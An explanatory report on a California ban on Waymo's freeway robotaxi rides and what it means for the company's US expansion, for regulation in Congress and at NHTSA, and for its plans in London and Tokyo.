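The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee has made more progress with trucks. On 22 May it voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The bill includes the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles that cross state lines. Waymo's taxis are too small to count as commercial vehicles under the usual federal definition, so the framework would probably not apply to them.

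Congressman Vince Fong, the California Republican who wrote the autonomous trucking framework, argued that other countries were rapidly adding driverless trucks to their supply chains (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). The industry association's general counsel told Trucking Dive that the framework set a high bar for safety and could override conflicting state laws. Marquette (2026) reported in *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking* that an advocate for smaller operators worried about manufacturers certifying their own trucks.

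On 28 July, the day before Waymo resumed public freeway rides, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a narrower bill that is more relevant to the freeway incidents. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would create standard procedures for driverless cars that encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) lists cars driving through construction zones among the incidents that prompted the bill. It seems better suited to a traffic break than to an ordinary lane closure, where there may be no emergency crew.

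NHTSA was already working on both problems. In July it said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). A week later, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Existing federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. Under a behaviour standard, NHTSA could treat entry into a closed lane as a violation without first establishing a defect.

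The agency also wants to remove some rules. Its head said he would "absolutely" consider dropping the requirement for steering wheels in driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). The two efforts are compatible because rules about closed lanes still matter for driverless cars, even if steering wheels are of little use in them.

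Congress and NHTSA began all of this work before the freeway ban, so none of it is a response. No documented action by Congress after 17 November cites the ban.

### Cities and unions

*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that city officials had taken their complaints to Washington in July, after driverless cars added to traffic jams on Independence Day and malfunctioned during a power cut. City leaders supported Mullin's bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). San Diego's dispute with Waymo also appears to predate the ban, since Paoletto's article on the ban links to an earlier Newsweek story, apparently from September, about a crackdown on the company there.

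The Teamsters' lawsuit against the DMV, filed on 5 August, concerns driverless trucks. The union argues that the DMV skipped a required study of the economic effects before adopting the April 2026 rules, and that the trucks put more than 200,000 drivers' jobs at risk. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, concedes in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) that the procedural complaint may have merit. But he objects that the union wants the rules repealed and has not asked the DMV to do the missing study. He considers the safety arguments a cover for protecting jobs.

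Dalton's point about the remedy is persuasive, although a union can reasonably care about both jobs and safety. Ordering the study would address the procedural fault without reopening the rest of what the DMV adopted in April, including the power it used against Waymo.

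## Effects on Waymo's expansion in the United States and abroad

At the end of October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Two weeks later, it was offering no freeway rides. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) called the suspension a setback for a company expanding rapidly in the US and other countries. So far, the suspension has mainly made trips slower in places Waymo already served. There is no evidence that Waymo cancelled or postponed a city launch because of the ban, and it was already awaiting official approval for its plans in London and Tokyo.

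### How fast Waymo was growing

The Independent reported that Waymo had 1,500 cars in October 2025, when the company announced its London plans. That figure was probably out of date or left out cars that were not carrying passengers, because Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems only two months later. The November 2026 recall covered 4,488 vehicles, about three times the Independent's figure, but the fleet probably grew by less than that over the 13 months.

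| Recall | Driving systems | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Systems with the faulty software release |
| Flooded roads, spring 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generation |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation systems able to use freeways without a driver |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |

If the flood recall and the November freeway recall both covered Waymo's whole fleet, the fleet grew by about 18% in just under seven months. The June freeway recall is a worse starting point for measuring growth because it left out the sixth-generation vehicles.

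Ridership is harder to track. Waymo (2026) reported over half a million trips a week in ten US cities at the end of March. It gave the same figure in September, when it served 15 cities, and news reports were still using it in December. Ridership could have grown a lot in that time, because "over half a million" is only a minimum. If weekly trips stayed near 500,000 while the fleet grew from 3,791 to 4,488 cars, the average fell from about 19 trips per car per day to 16. The first freeway pause might explain part of such a fall, but so could expansion into new cities with few riders.

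Before the pause, Waymo offered freeway rides in only a third of its 15 service areas. Those areas include its oldest and busiest markets, so the pause probably left well over a third of its riders with fewer options for longer trips.

### The August approval in California

On 14 August 2026 the CPUC allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in the larger territory that the DMV had approved in November 2025, and to use its Ojai van there. The commission took 198 days to approve the request, compared with six weeks for an expansion in 2024. In May its staff had asked for more information about how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions.

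San Diego's public transport agency and its taxi advisory committee both objected. The agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say in whether driverless taxis could operate. The taxi committee worried about drivers' jobs. The California Public Utilities Commission explained that its staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements. Driving safety was a matter for the DMV, and local control belonged in the commission's separate work on new rules.

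Because of this division, the freeway ban did not cancel the August approval. Waymo still holds the DMV deployment permit that the commission requires, so it can keep charging for rides throughout the larger territory. It opened in San Diego less than three weeks after the approval and could open in Sacramento the same way, on surface streets.

### Which plans need freeways

The need for freeways depends largely on the size of the service area. Waymo's Las Vegas area covered 24 square miles in October, about the size of a square five miles across. A car averaging 20 mph would cross it in 15 minutes, so a freeway could save only a few minutes. San Francisco to San Jose is nearly 50 miles, which would take about two and a half hours at the same speed.

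Most of Waymo's autumn expansion did not rely on freeways. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October (Waymo, 2026), and none of these cities had freeway rides. Two weeks later it enlarged its territory in five places, of which only Los Angeles and the Bay Area had freeway rides. But each enlargement makes the average trip longer, so a service that works without freeways at first may need them later.

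The effect of losing freeway access varies by airport. Waymo began serving the San Antonio and Las Vegas airports in October without offering freeway rides in either city. Las Vegas's airport is next to the Strip, so surface streets are enough for many trips. The trip from San Jose to San Francisco International is much longer, so the ban affects that route far more.

Waymo most clearly needs freeways for its plans to link service areas. The direct road from San Francisco to Oakland is Interstate 80 over the Bay Bridge, and the drive around the southern end of the bay is roughly 90 miles. On the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, Interstate 5 is the only public through road across Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base. The DMV's approved territory includes both ends of each trip, but Waymo can't offer a practical taxi ride between them until it resumes freeway driving.

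### Launches since the ban

Waymo's planned 2026 launch in Washington, D.C., stalled in November because of a split city council, not because of freeways. *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report of 6 December, says the council divided 3–3 over a proposal to create driverless testing permits. Waymo said the delay would hold back investment and jobs. Some council members may have had the freeway incidents in mind, but there is no evidence that the incidents changed a vote.

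Freeway launches are more likely to have been delayed. Waymo had been planning freeway service in Dallas and Atlanta, but it cannot offer public freeway rides in either city during the national pause. It also has little reason to add new freeway areas before it reopens the old ones.

The first pause is weak evidence of how a freeway pause affects launches in new cities. Waymo appears to have opened no new cities during its ten weeks without freeways, and then opened four in about two weeks in September. The pause may have delayed some of them by occupying engineers and managers, but San Diego was also waiting for the CPUC, and Waymo was handling the flood recall at the same time. A similar delay this winter would be easy to miss, because Waymo does not have to announce changes to unpublished launch dates.

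Alphabet has made no widely reported statement to investors about the ban. It normally publishes quarterly results in late October and early February, so the ban came between two regular reports. Faisal writes that the recent setbacks have damaged Waymo's reputation on Wall Street, but gives no figure. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, before either freeway pause.

### London and the British permit system

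Waymo's London launch was behind schedule before the ban. In January 2026, the company planned to start a pilot service in April and a full public service as soon as September (Road Safety GB, *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis*, 2026). In April, it instead began autonomous driving with trained specialists at the wheel, after its staff had manually driven tens of thousands of miles on London roads (Waymo, 2026). Faisal's December count of 15 cities matches the number of US cities Waymo gave in September, so the London service had evidently still not opened to the public.

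One of the two ways a company can put a self-driving taxi on London's streets is to get private hire licences from Transport for London, the city's transport authority, but a licensed driver must then sit in the driver's seat and remain legally responsible for the car. Uber and the British company Wayve did this for the service they opened on 3 September, which *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) described as the city's first self-driving taxi service.

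To remove the driver, a company needs an Automated Passenger Services permit under Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has run the permit scheme since 15 May 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The scheme covers trials with and without a safety driver. By early September, no operator had completed the first stage in London.

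Under the Act, a permit sets out where the service may run, which vehicles it may use and what conditions apply. If the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, must also consent. The Act also allows the authorities to vary, suspend or withdraw a permit, so in principle they could copy California by barring a company's cars from motorways while letting the rest of its service continue.

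The permits allow small pilots while Britain prepares the rest of its regulatory system. Fortune (2025) reported that a larger rollout could not begin until the Act was fully in force, in the second half of 2027. The government will then authorise vehicles as self-driving and license the companies that run them without a driver.

Waymo's cars in Britain will need a safety level "at least as high as careful and competent human drivers", according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Plans to Bring Its Driverless Taxis to London in 2026*. That is a stricter standard than the average human driver, the benchmark in Waymo's crash statistics. The California incursions would matter under the British standard even if nobody was hurt, because a careful and competent driver does not steer between cones into a lane where people are working.

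Waymo's published London plans do not mention motorways. newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025) gave the initial test area as 259 square kilometres (100 square miles), about a sixth of Greater London. The motorways that reach London mostly end in its outer areas, so a taxi service in central London can work without them. Heathrow Airport would be the most obvious reason to add motorway driving. The usual route there from the centre includes the M4, although the A4, a main road, runs roughly parallel.

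### Tokyo

Waymo plans to open a driverless service in Tokyo in 2027 with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reported that the companies had been testing in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025, with Nihon Kotsu drivers still in the cars in September 2026. They expect to start with a small fleet and grow to about 100 cars. The date depends on approval from national and local authorities and on further tests of the cars and the taxi operation, according to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*.

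Japan has allowed driverless services with official approval since April 2023. The transport ministry approves the driving system for particular conditions. The operator then needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, and must assign someone to supervise the cars. The supervisor can work remotely. A company that charges passengers also needs permission to run a taxi business. The Interstate 280 incident could be awkward for Waymo in Japan because the commission might want to know why a car tried to get past the police.

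Waymo's Tokyo plan does not include expressways either. Waymo describes a service in "key Tokyo neighborhoods", which the cars can reach on ordinary streets. Trips to Narita Airport, about 40 miles from the centre, would be impractical without an expressway.

On 30 October, 12 days before the ban, Waymo and Toyota announced that they would begin testing a fleet of driverless Toyota bZ4X electric cars in Japan in 2027 (Waymo, 2026). Toyota will build the cars and fit Waymo's hardware in the same factory in Aichi Prefecture. The companies plan to take the cars to Britain and other markets later. They had not decided where in Japan the cars would run, according to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*. The agreement would give Waymo another source of vehicles, but Waymo would still have to show that its driving system worked in a new car.

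### What officials abroad have said

No regulator, minister or partner company in Britain or Japan appears to have publicly linked a decision to the California ban. British ministers had welcomed Waymo before either freeway pause. Lilian Greenwood, the local transport minister, said at Waymo's London event in January that the government was supporting the company and other operators through its passenger pilots. Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* quotes her telling Waymo she was "delighted that you chose London as your first European city".

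The day after the pause became public, Robinson (2026) asked in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* what it meant for the UK. The pause probably has little effect on the UK timetable, since Waymo was already waiting for a permit and can start without motorways. It may matter more when officials review Waymo's evidence. Malay Mail (2026) described Japan as more cautious about driverless taxis than the US or China, so Japanese officials may also look closely at the failed repairs.

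Waymo relies heavily on its US safety record to promote itself abroad. In the Toyota announcement, Dolgov said Waymo's cars were "up to 20x safer than human drivers" in terms of serious crash injuries. That claim is based mostly on city driving, so it remains relevant to central London and Tokyo despite the freeway ban. Officials there have more reason to ask about cones and hand signals, because both cities have plenty of road works, and the equipment and officers' uniforms look different from those in California. Changes of this kind reduced accuracy in the Carnegie Mellon tests of work-zone detection.

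### Rivals

The DMV's order restricted only Waymo's permits, but its reasoning could apply to any California permit holder whose cars kept entering closed lanes.

Tesla is growing quickly in Texas and Florida with the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, and recently overtook Waymo in the number of robotaxis registered in Texas, according to Faisal. Its Austin service began using freeways in September 2025, but with an employee in the driver's seat. That is impossible in a Cybercab, so Tesla would have to rely on software alone to handle a closed lane. It is unclear whether Cybercabs carry passengers on freeways. If they do in Austin, Tesla now has an advantage over Waymo on longer trips there.

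Amazon's Zoox has begun taking bookings through Uber in Las Vegas. Zoox designed its service for city streets, so a freeway ban like Waymo's would have little effect on its current business.

Some Chinese operators have more experience on fast roads. Baidu began robotaxi trips between Wuhan and its airport in 2023, partly on expressways, although it is unclear how many had no safety operator on board. The California order does not apply in China, and US rules bar Chinese driving software from new cars from the 2027 model year. Baidu is more likely to compete with Waymo in London, where Baidu plans a service through Lyft, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year*.

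If a rival applies to sell driverless freeway rides in California, the DMV now has good reason to ask, before rides begin, for evidence of how the company's cars handle closed lanes.
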